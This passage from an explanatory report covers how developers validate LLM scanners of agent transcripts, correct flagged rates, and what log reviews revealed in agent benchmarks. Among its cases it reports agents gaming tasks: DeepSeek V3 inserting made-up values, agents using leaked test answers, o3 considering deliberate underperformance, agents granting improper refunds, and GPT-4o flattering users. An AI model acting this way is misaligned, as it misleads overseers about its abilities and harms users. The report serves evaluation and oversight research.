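The scanner read whole transcripts. Stopping at the first sign of refusal would have required less processing, but an agent that refused in its third message and solved the challenge in its fortieth would then have looked like one that never tried. However, language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. For behaviour that fits within a few messages, such as a failed command, Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting the transcript into smaller pieces.

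The researchers tried the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more. It sometimes continued the security challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make clear that it should grade the transcript. To address other common errors, they recommend that a scanner cite the passage it relies on, because it may report something that is not in the transcript, and that it explain its decision before giving a label, which makes mistakes easier to find. They also suggest an "other" category, which can reveal cases the researcher had not thought of.

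### Checking the scanner against human labels

To validate a scanner, a person labels some transcripts and compares the labels with the scanner's. Sensitivity, also called recall, is then the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that have the behaviour.

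Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals, and 99.0% accuracy over the four categories. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. They name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attribute the scores to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them. Only one of the researchers labelled the validation set, which the team considered acceptable because refusal is relatively objective. For subjective categories, such as harmfulness, they recommend several human raters who have not seen the scanner's answers.

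A high F1 score on a validation set can also overstate how well a scanner will work on a full log. A scanner with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 score of 0.86 if half the transcripts in the validation set contain the behaviour. If only 4% contain it, the score is 0.53, because false alarms from the many ordinary transcripts outnumber the correct flags. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing a validation set that covers every category, which helps find mistakes but makes rare behaviour more common in the set than in the log.

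### Inspect Scout and Docent

Dubois and colleagues built their scanners in Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs. Inspect Scout can run a scanner on thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool also reads logs from several other systems, so teams can use it on tests they ran outside Inspect.

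Scout can show human labels beside a scanner's results. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, developers typically make these labels by looking through transcripts, picking good examples and writing down the right answer for each. Scout then reports the percentage of results that match the labels. The guide calls this a "rough heuristic" for judging changes to a prompt, and it should not be used for much more. Hand-picked examples may be clearer than most transcripts, and a useless scanner can still match most of the labels. If 4% of the transcripts in a random set contain the behaviour, a scanner that never flags anything matches 96% of the labels.

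Docent, from Transluce, lets a developer ask a question about a set of transcripts in plain language. A coding agent turns the question into a plan, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains. Some steps in the plan are database queries that select or count runs exactly. In others, a language model reads the selected material. In one example, a query selects 100 transcripts and a model writes a one- or two-sentence summary of the mistakes in each. A second query then collects the summaries, and another model sorts them into five to ten categories.

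Each step of the plan can lose information, but the developer can inspect each one. The query in the example is named "Sample 100 transcripts", but it takes the first 100 in order of identifier, which is a random sample only if the identifiers are random. The model that makes the categories receives only the summaries, so it cannot detect a mistake that the first model left out of them.

Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there is no valid one. A developer who wants to know whether one agent explores files for longer than another should have the model measure exploration in each transcript separately, then compare the figures herself. Transluce recommends direct comparisons by a model only for suggesting hypotheses.

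### Summaries of real use

Anthropic's Clio system starts without a particular behaviour to look for. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends because it shows broad patterns in how people use the company's Claude models without anyone reading millions of conversations. A language model describes a feature of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, the system next removes groups with few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for personal information.

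The minimum group size protects privacy but also hides rare behaviour. *CLIOPATRA* gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. At that size, a behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would need about 2.5 million conversations to appear as a group, and the software would have to put all 50 instances together. If Claude invented refund policies for shoes, flights and phones, a map of users' requests would probably scatter those conversations among groups about shopping, travel and electronics.

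A map of requests also shows what people asked for, but not how well the model answered. The software could extract a feature of the replies instead, but someone would have to think of it first. As with summarised reasoning, a reader cannot check the summaries without the original text.

### When people read only what a scanner flags

A scanner is a display rule if people read only the transcripts it flags. A scanner with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 80% of transcripts with the behaviour and 5% of those without it, so the ratio r from the start of the report is 16. A behaviour present in 4% of all transcripts will therefore appear in 40% of the ones people read. They will also see almost nothing of any behaviour for which nobody wrote a scanner.

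Even if a scanner notices a problem, the people who would act on it may never find out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The model could also note suspected bugs, but a separate pass/fail check decided which conversations counted as failures.

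Reviewers found 23 distinct defects in one batch of 100 conversations for which the pass/fail check reported no failures. Many of the defects depended on several turns. For example, the agent might lose track of an order when a customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order".

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the cart or the confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 conversations lost marks for brand voice. The pass/fail check was based only on technical failures and a few fixed rules, not on the scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the notes were right, so these figures do not show how accurate the judge was. The study covers one company's agent, and its authors work in the industry,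 but anyone who builds alerts from a judge's scores could overlook such notes in the same way.

### Correcting the flagged share

To find out what a scanner misses, a person has to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. If 400 of 10,000 transcripts contain the behaviour, a scanner with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly flag 320 transcripts and wrongly flag 480. The 80 it missed would be among the 9,200 unflagged transcripts.

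| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Behaviour absent | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The scanner flags 8% of the transcripts, twice the true rate of 4%, and only 320 of its 800 flags (40%) are right. A developer who knows the scanner's sensitivity and specificity can recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

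The estimated true rate here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the scanner would produce if the behaviour never occurred, and the denominator allows for the cases it misses. Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper about screening tests.

The share of transcripts this scanner flags is higher than a behaviour's true rate when that rate is below 20%, and lower when it is above 20%.

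| True rate | Flagged share | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If such a judge marks 30% of a model's answers as correct, the formula that corrects for its errors gives a true rate of zero, because the judge would mark 30% as correct even if every answer were wrong.

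Correcting for a classifier's errors sometimes changes the estimated rate very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as having security weaknesses. Corrected for the classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2%, the rate was 26.5%. The paper attributes the small change to the high specificity, but the rate was also close to 25%, where this classifier's false alarms and misses cancel out. If only 1% of the add-ons had a weakness, the same classifier would have flagged 6.6%.

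### Choosing and weighting the transcripts to label

A random set of transcripts gives fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but it may contain few examples of a rare behaviour. Labelling separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged transcripts is more efficient. From the 10,000 above, a developer might label 100 of the 800 flagged transcripts and 230 of the 9,200 unflagged ones. On average, she would find the behaviour in 40 of the flagged transcripts she labelled and 2 of the unflagged ones.

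If she pools the 330 labels without weighting them, sensitivity appears to be 40/42, or 95%, and specificity 228/288, or 79%. With those values, the formula gives an impossible true rate of −17%. Each flagged transcript in her sample represents 8 in the log, and each unflagged one represents 40. Weighting the labels accordingly gives the correct sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. She can also estimate the true rate without the formula by adding up the weighted positive cases: 40 × 8 + 2 × 40 = 400, or 4% of the log.

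*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also recommends choosing validation examples by the same random procedure as the data and weighting them in the same way, because error rates from a conveniently chosen validation set can distort the correction.

The method also affects precision. With 330 human labels in each case, the standard errors for the 4% rate are roughly as follows.

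| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Label a random set, estimate the scanner's error rates and apply the formula | 1.7 points |
| Label a random set and count the cases, without a scanner | 1.1 points |
| Label flagged and unflagged samples and weight them | 0.7 points |

When a behaviour is rare and the scanner is this inaccurate, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than counting the human labels alone. Its advantage is that a developer may be able to reuse the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same sensitivity and specificity can in principle be used for several models, provided the judge makes errors at the same rate on each.

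### Where the correction fails

That condition may not hold. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains unbiased despite some differences between the labelled set and the new data. For instance, refusals can be more common in one than the other, because sensitivity concerns only transcripts with refusals and specificity only those without. But if an old model refused openly and a new one quietly abandons tasks, the scanner's sensitivity on the old model's transcripts is a poor guide to its sensitivity on the new one's.

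The correction is also very imprecise if sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 100%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the correction divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Small validation sets also make estimates imprecise. Lee and colleagues calculate that, in one setting, a 95% interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 human labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples for each side of its comparisons and concluded that these were too few for a precise corrected figure. Comparisons between two systems are especially vulnerable to scanner errors, because the scanner may make different errors on each system. When the paper allowed for an error of five points in each rate, only one of its three comparisons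 still had a clear winner.

If a scanner flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering agent. Its pass/fail check flagged no failures, so they had to read the conversations to learn anything about how often the agent went wrong.

### One dangerous act or a frequency

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of an analysis determines how much evidence it needs. A search for a coding agent that deletes a database needs only a few confirmed incidents. Deletions are rare and easy to recognise, so a person can check every flagged transcript and discard the false alarms. A missed deletion is much worse than a false alarm, because nobody will look at that transcript again. A claim about how often a behaviour occurs, or whether it causes failure, needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

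Estimating a rate from flags alone and finding every deletion therefore call for different scanners. If 5 of 10,000 transcripts contain a deletion, the scanner with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 504, and there is a 67% chance that it misses at least one deletion. A scanner with 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags about 2,000 and has a 5% chance of missing any. The second scanner would be a poor choice for estimating a rate that way, but it suits someone who wants to find all five deletions and is willing to check about 2,000 flags.

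If a scanner's sensitivity is known, a search that finds nothing can still support an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. Dividing the rule-of-three bound by the sensitivity allows for missed cases. With no confirmed case in 10,000 transcripts, the 95% upper bound is 0.03% for a perfect scanner, 0.04% at 80% sensitivity and 0.15% at 20%.

Measuring a scanner's sensitivity is hardest when the behaviour is very rare, because a few hundred random transcripts will probably contain no examples. Dubois and colleagues suggest creating artificial examples, or running a broader scanner first and reviewing its results by hand. To find agents that cheat by looking up answers, for example, a developer could first flag every use of the internet. Both methods may make the scanner being tested seem more sensitive than it is, since artificial examples may be more obvious than real ones and the broader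 scanner can miss cases too.

### Measured accuracy and disagreement between judges

Measurements from 2026 vary widely with the task. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper made a similar point. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the harder job of judging whether an agent had made a mistake or the task it was given was flawed. Each model read transcripts of failed runs from 50 airline customer-service tasks, along with the airline's policy and the answer key.

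| Judge and target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, similar review comments | 87% | 97% | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* |
| Classifier, security weaknesses in add-ons | 83% | 94% | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| GPT-5, flawed test tasks | 92% | 52% | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, flawed test tasks | 96% | 64% | Kirgis and colleagues |

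Only the last two rows concern agent transcripts, and their percentages are based on 25 flawed and 25 sound tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the flawed tasks but also 12 of the sound ones.

Trusting two judges when they agree does not solve the problem. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 40 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 28 if each had flagged tasks at random at the same rate. In 29 of those 40 cases both judges flagged the task, but the counts imply that human reviewers found six or seven of these tasks sound. Disagreement is more useful because it shows a developer which transcripts to read first, and Dubois and colleagues recommend using it this way.

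The human labels are also open to doubt. A separate team from Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Kirgis and colleagues almost as often, on 40. Kirgis and colleagues also checked the tasks after getting initial automated results, so their labels may not be fully independent of the models' verdicts.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using a language model to scan transcripts doesn't solve the problem of evaluation, because somebody must then evaluate the scanner. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader. That is plausible, but in their own test GPT-5 flagged almost half of the sound tasks. Comparing a scanner's results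 with a sample of human labels shows how far to trust it, provided the labellers agree on what they are looking for.

### When the reader's own criteria change

People often change their definition of a behaviour as they read transcripts. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after observing that people need criteria to grade outputs but work them out partly by grading. Transluce notes in its documentation for Docent that people easily recognise behaviour such as cheating or flattery but find it hard to describe precisely, and that a language model applies the description literally.

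While reviewing the refusal scanner's validation results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include giving up on the grounds that a challenge was unsolvable, then reran the scanner. The change helped to separate different ways of not doing the task but made the category less objective. An agent that correctly reports a broken environment has not refused, but a scanner may be unable to distinguish such a report from a refusal without information about whether the environment worked.

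Changing the definition of a behaviour can change its measured rate even if the model behaves the same. If 20 of 400 runs were refusals under the old definition, and the new one also counted 12 runs that ended with the agent claiming that the task was unsolvable, the refusal rate would rise from 5% to 8%. A developer who compared last month's 5% with this month's 8% might conclude that an update had made the model less cooperative. To compare the two months, she has to apply the final definition to both sets of transcripts, and a person has to relabel any earlier examples that the change affects.

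The scanner also needs a new test after its definition changes. Dubois and colleagues tested the revised scanner on the same validation set that had prompted the revision, so better results could partly reflect its fit to those examples. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating the final version on transcripts not used to refine it. The same applies when a developer replaces a scanner's language model, because another model may interpret the same instructions differently.

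## What full logs showed that scores and highlights had hidden

Reading transcripts takes time that a team could spend running more tests, so it is worth doing only if it can change the team's conclusions about a model. It has done so in several published cases. The most detailed account is of a test of airline support agents.

### Faulty tasks in an airline test

τ-Bench Airline, developed by the company Sierra, tests whether an agent can deal with an airline's customers. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to talk to it, look up and change bookings in a database, and follow a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues analysed results for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, was 20.8%. An airline that saw only this figure would probably conclude that such agents are far too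 unreliable to use.

The transcripts suggested that faulty tasks were another explanation. The researchers first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and for signs that more capable agents were failing more often than weaker ones, which may mean that the grader is rejecting correct solutions. The two judges described earlier, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reviewed failed runs, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

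| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key expects the agent to cancel a basic economy booking that does not meet the policy's conditions |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions do not say which booking to cancel |
| The database or the grading contains an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

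When the researchers dropped these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original score had understated the agents' ability by nearly half. If both figures are plain averages over tasks, the agents averaged about 1.6% on the dropped half of the test, so removing it was bound to nearly double the score. Nobody repaired the faulty tasks and ran them again, so the agents' success rate on a corrected 50-task test could be higher or lower than 40.0%.

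The automated search was also limited to faults that lowered scores. The two models had instructions to stop at any run the benchmark marked as a success, so they could not flag a task for accepting wrong solutions.

The earlier review by Amazon's team supports the main finding. It had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25, and Kirgis and colleagues write that they found it only after finishing their own analysis. Even if only those 20 tasks are faulty, two fifths of the test could not show whether an agent was capable.

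In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers then used a language model to search the transcripts for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The score does not separate these failures from others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

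The grader may well have failed most of the runs in which an agent gave in, but it would also have failed an agent that booked the wrong flight by mistake. An airline would want to tell these failures apart, because customers who learn that an agent gives in under pressure will keep pressing it. The fourfold difference is a rough estimate from only 13 tasks, and the paper gives no error rates for the model that searched for these concessions.

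### Answers found online and in the prompt

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent tests, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. The leaderboard shows each agent's accuracy and cost, but the team also stored and published the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. For four of the tests, the team used GPT-5, through Docent, to search 2,184 transcripts for behaviour such as tool errors, violations of instructions and cheating.

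One of the four, AssistantBench, consists of questions that an agent should answer by searching the web. In eight cases, an agent came across the correct answer in a published copy of the test or in a research paper. One task was to find the closest place to eat near Harkness Memorial State Park that is still open at 11pm on Wednesdays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a dataset containing the question and the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then planned a search to confirm the answer. If it went on to answer "McDonald's", it would get the same score as an agent that had checked the restaurants' opening hours.

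The eight cases may include fewer than eight undeserved passes, so the leak may have changed AssistantBench scores very little. The paper prints three of the cases, and in two of them the agent did not use the answer it had found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised that the page was a benchmark task and went back to searching for the real answer, and GPT-4.1 returned a blank.

Agents also took shortcuts on CORE-Bench, where they have to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. When o4-mini could not run a set of simulations, it guessed which of two scheduling methods had used more energy, based on how such methods usually behave. DeepSeek V3 edited a script to insert made-up values. Kapoor and colleagues give these as examples, but their tables of how often each behaviour occurred omit shortcuts.

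The most serious discovery was in the scaffold, the program the team had used to run τ-Bench. It came from the test's official repository and shows the model worked examples before each task. The Docent search showed that some of these examples came from the test itself. The team excluded all the results from these runs, which had cost about $1,000. The team could have found the overlap without any logs by comparing the file of examples with the test, but nobody did so before paying for the runs.

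The leaked examples invalidated the scores from that scaffold, but the transcripts still showed mistakes that could cost customers or the airline money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the instructions allowed $100. These are still evidence that the agents can make such mistakes, since an agent that has seen parts of the test should, if anything, make fewer of them.

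### Checks on the flagged transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues had people check some of GPT-5's flags.

| Test | Behaviour flagged | Flags checked | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | The agent broke an instruction | 49 | 87% |
| τ-Bench | The agent used the right tool with a wrong argument | 36 | 94% |
| CORE-Bench | The agent verified its own results | 31 | 100% |

Most flags for these three behaviours were right, although 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision of about 89%. The team did not report checking the cheating flags. It also did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder than confirming flagged ones. There may therefore have been more than eight leaked answers.

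GPT-5 read successful runs as well as failed ones, which makes it possible to see whether a behaviour was more common in failures.

| Test and behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode, tool error | 98% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench, broken instruction | 63% | 28% |
| AssistantBench, obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |

SciCode asks agents to program scientific calculations, and a run counts as successful here if it passed at least one part of the task. Every successful run had a tool error, as did almost every failed run. A developer who read only the failed runs might blame the tools. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing failed runs with successful ones before drawing any conclusion about causes.

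Much of the gap in the AssistantBench row follows from the definition that GPT-5 applied, which counts obstacles such as browser crashes only in runs that ended without a final answer. Such runs can hardly ever succeed, so the row is weaker evidence than it seems that these obstacles caused many of the failures. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an obstacle might only have exposed the agent's next error. To find out, they would have had to fix the problem and restart each run from the point of failure, which they could not afford.

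### Correct answers marked wrong

In late November 2025, the same leaderboard showed Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 42% on CORE-Bench. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then reported a much better result with a different scaffold and pointed out several grading errors. The team spent three days checking his findings and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* on 3 December.

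| Scaffold and grading | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| The leaderboard's standard scaffold, graded automatically | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, graded automatically | 78% |
| Claude Code, with grading errors corrected by hand | 95% |

The first 36-point rise came from changing the scaffold. Only the last 17 points came from looking at the answers. The team accepted eight answers that the software had rejected, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

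The grading errors had two causes. Some questions had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. The other cause was statistical. When the team built CORE-Bench, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives

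m ± 4.97s

If the three results are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, s is 0.02 and the interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.92. But if the code gives the same number each time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs by a rounding error in the last decimal place is marked wrong.

The team had checked every paper by hand and still missed these faults, partly because few agents had got far enough to reveal them. The best agents scored about 20% when CORE-Bench was new. Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a method slightly different from what the team had expected, and the grader rejected the answer.

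Hand grading made the result harder to compare with others. The post gives a corrected score only for Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62% with Claude Code comes from the automatic grader. Some of the 33-point gap between them may be due to the grading. The leaderboard was also inconsistent. In May 2026, its page for the Claude Code scaffold still listed Opus 4.5's score as 77.78%, while its page for the CORE-Bench Hard test had a notice that manual scoring had fixed some errors and that the test was solved.

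If a team rereads only failed runs, its corrections can only raise the score. The post does not mention a search for undeserved passes, although the leaderboard's earlier logs had shown agents guessing on this same test. It does mention that τ-Bench once counted empty responses as successes, a fault nobody would find by reading failed runs.

A similar case concerns HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks used by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Citing a 2025 social media post by METR, Kirgis and colleagues write that a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They do not say whether METR found the bug by reading transcripts, or whether the 16% is relative or in percentage points. The update log on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does not list the bug.

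METR's later revision of its tasks suggests that such faults were not isolated. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily get credit without doing the task. In 13 of the updated tasks, only the human time estimate changed, so METR removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, about a third.

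Reading the logs of a model's runs cannot reveal every error in a published number. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR calculates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in that fit, and correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

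A made-up example shows how sensitive the time horizon is to the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the natural logarithm of its odds of success falls by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. If that amount is 0.5, the curve reaches 50% at 6.8 hours. If it is 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at 5.7 hours, which is 16% lower. An error in the curve could therefore make the published time horizon wrong even if someone had read every transcript and confirmed every grade.

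### An update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 differs from the other cases because the first warning came from people who had used the model, before anyone is known to have reviewed its logs. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release.

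| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but no test used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version | These users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update and now calls that the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' impressions.

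The A/B test may have failed to detect the problem because it relied on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and the A/B test measured success partly by such ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on such a test.

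The A/B test produced real conversations that could have revealed the new version's flattery. OpenAI reports only aggregate results from the test and does not mention anyone reading the conversations. After the release, the company watched early usage and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version the next day. The company does not say in its account whether reading conversations played any part in this.

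A change of this kind is hard to identify from a few conversations. Suppose the share of replies with excessive praise had risen from 10% to 25%. A tester who read 20 replies from the new version would see four or fewer such replies about 41% of the time, and might only sense that something had changed. Someone who compared 200 stored replies from each version would expect about 20 with excessive praise from the old one and 50 from the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But they would have to be looking for excessive praise, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time without making it part of the release checks.

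This case does not show that testers' impressions should always outweigh scores. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but does not say how often testers had misgivings about an update that turned out well. If some testers find every new version slightly off, their doubts about this one were a weak warning. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

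### How often logs change a conclusion

These cases show that a closer look at stored runs can correct a wrong conclusion, but not how often it does, because people wrote about them after finding something. Publication is a form of selective display, so the same formula applies. If 10% of log reviews uncovered a serious fault, and teams were 20 times as likely to publish those reviews as the others, about 69% of published reviews would report a serious fault.

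The cases are also less independent than they look. Kapoor, Kirgis and two of their colleagues worked on both the leaderboard and the τ-Bench reanalysis, and the leaderboard's team made the CORE-Bench correction. The τ-Bench reanalysis appears in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which argues for reading logs. The paper's table of faults from other organisations collects examples of problems, so it cannot show how many reviews found none.

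None of these teams describes a full review that left its conclusions unchanged, but some of their results come close. Half of the tasks in τ-Bench Airline passed the check by Kirgis and colleagues, and 21 tasks passed both their check and Amazon's. The leaderboard's tests are a very small sample, but its team chose them before knowing what the logs would show. Kapoor and colleagues searched the transcripts of four tests and reported something of interest in all of them, but excluded results from only one. For the other three, the logs mostly helped explain the scores.

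The CORE-Bench case also shows that a log review can miss a serious fault. In a review for the leaderboard earlier in 2025, GPT-5 searched CORE-Bench transcripts for six kinds of agent behaviour, such as breaking instructions and taking shortcuts. The resulting paper does not mention the grading errors that Carlini reported later that year. A wrongly rejected answer is a fault in the grader, so a search for agent behaviours would not find it unless someone compared the answer with the grader's decision.

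METR's routine checks could provide better evidence of how often log reviews change a result, because METR does them whether or not anyone suspects a problem. For each model it evaluates, METR launches six runs of every task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring, and several people review the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. METR describes this process on its results page but does not report there how many runs the reviewers rescored or how often the checks left a model's result unchanged.

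### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Most of the faults described here were in the tests rather than the agents, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built test would not need its logs checked for such faults. They argue that developers still need to read logs because nobody can foresee every way an agent will solve a task or avoid solving it, and that this gets harder as tasks become longer and success becomes less clear-cut.

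The cases give some support to both sides. Comparing two files would have revealed the leaked τ-Bench examples, and someone could have checked the airline test's answer key against its policy before running any agent. More careful construction would have taken less work there than reading transcripts. But the CORE-Bench team had been careful, running every paper's code three times and allowing for variation in the results, and the grader still rejected correct solutions that the team had not expected. Reading answers from a stronger agent showed the team what to fix, so in practice log reading is one way benchmarks improve.

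Even a perfectly graded test would leave out some of what developers need to know. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then gave an honest answer. A model that had never considered underperforming would get the same score. They also cite Levy and colleagues' analysis of web agents, in which nearly 40% of successful tasks involved a policy violation.

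A second objection is that only results matter, so success by an unexpected shortcut is still success, and separate tests can cover safety. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that found "McDonald's" in a copy of the test has shown that it can search the web, but it will find no copy when a real customer asks about a different park. The objection is stronger where the shortcut would also work in real use. A programmer who wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent wrote the fix or found it in an existing library.

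Cost is a more practical objection. A language model may have to read million-token transcripts several times while researchers refine its instructions, and the same money would pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues believe that reading a small set of logs closely is usually worth more than additional runs. They do not test this, and whether it is true depends on the kind of error. More runs reduce the effect of chance, which may be the main problem when a developer is comparing two similar prompts, but they do not correct a faulty answer key. If Kirgis and colleagues had run each airline task a hundred times instead of reading the transcripts, they would have estimated the score very precisely, but it would still have included 25 faulty tasks.
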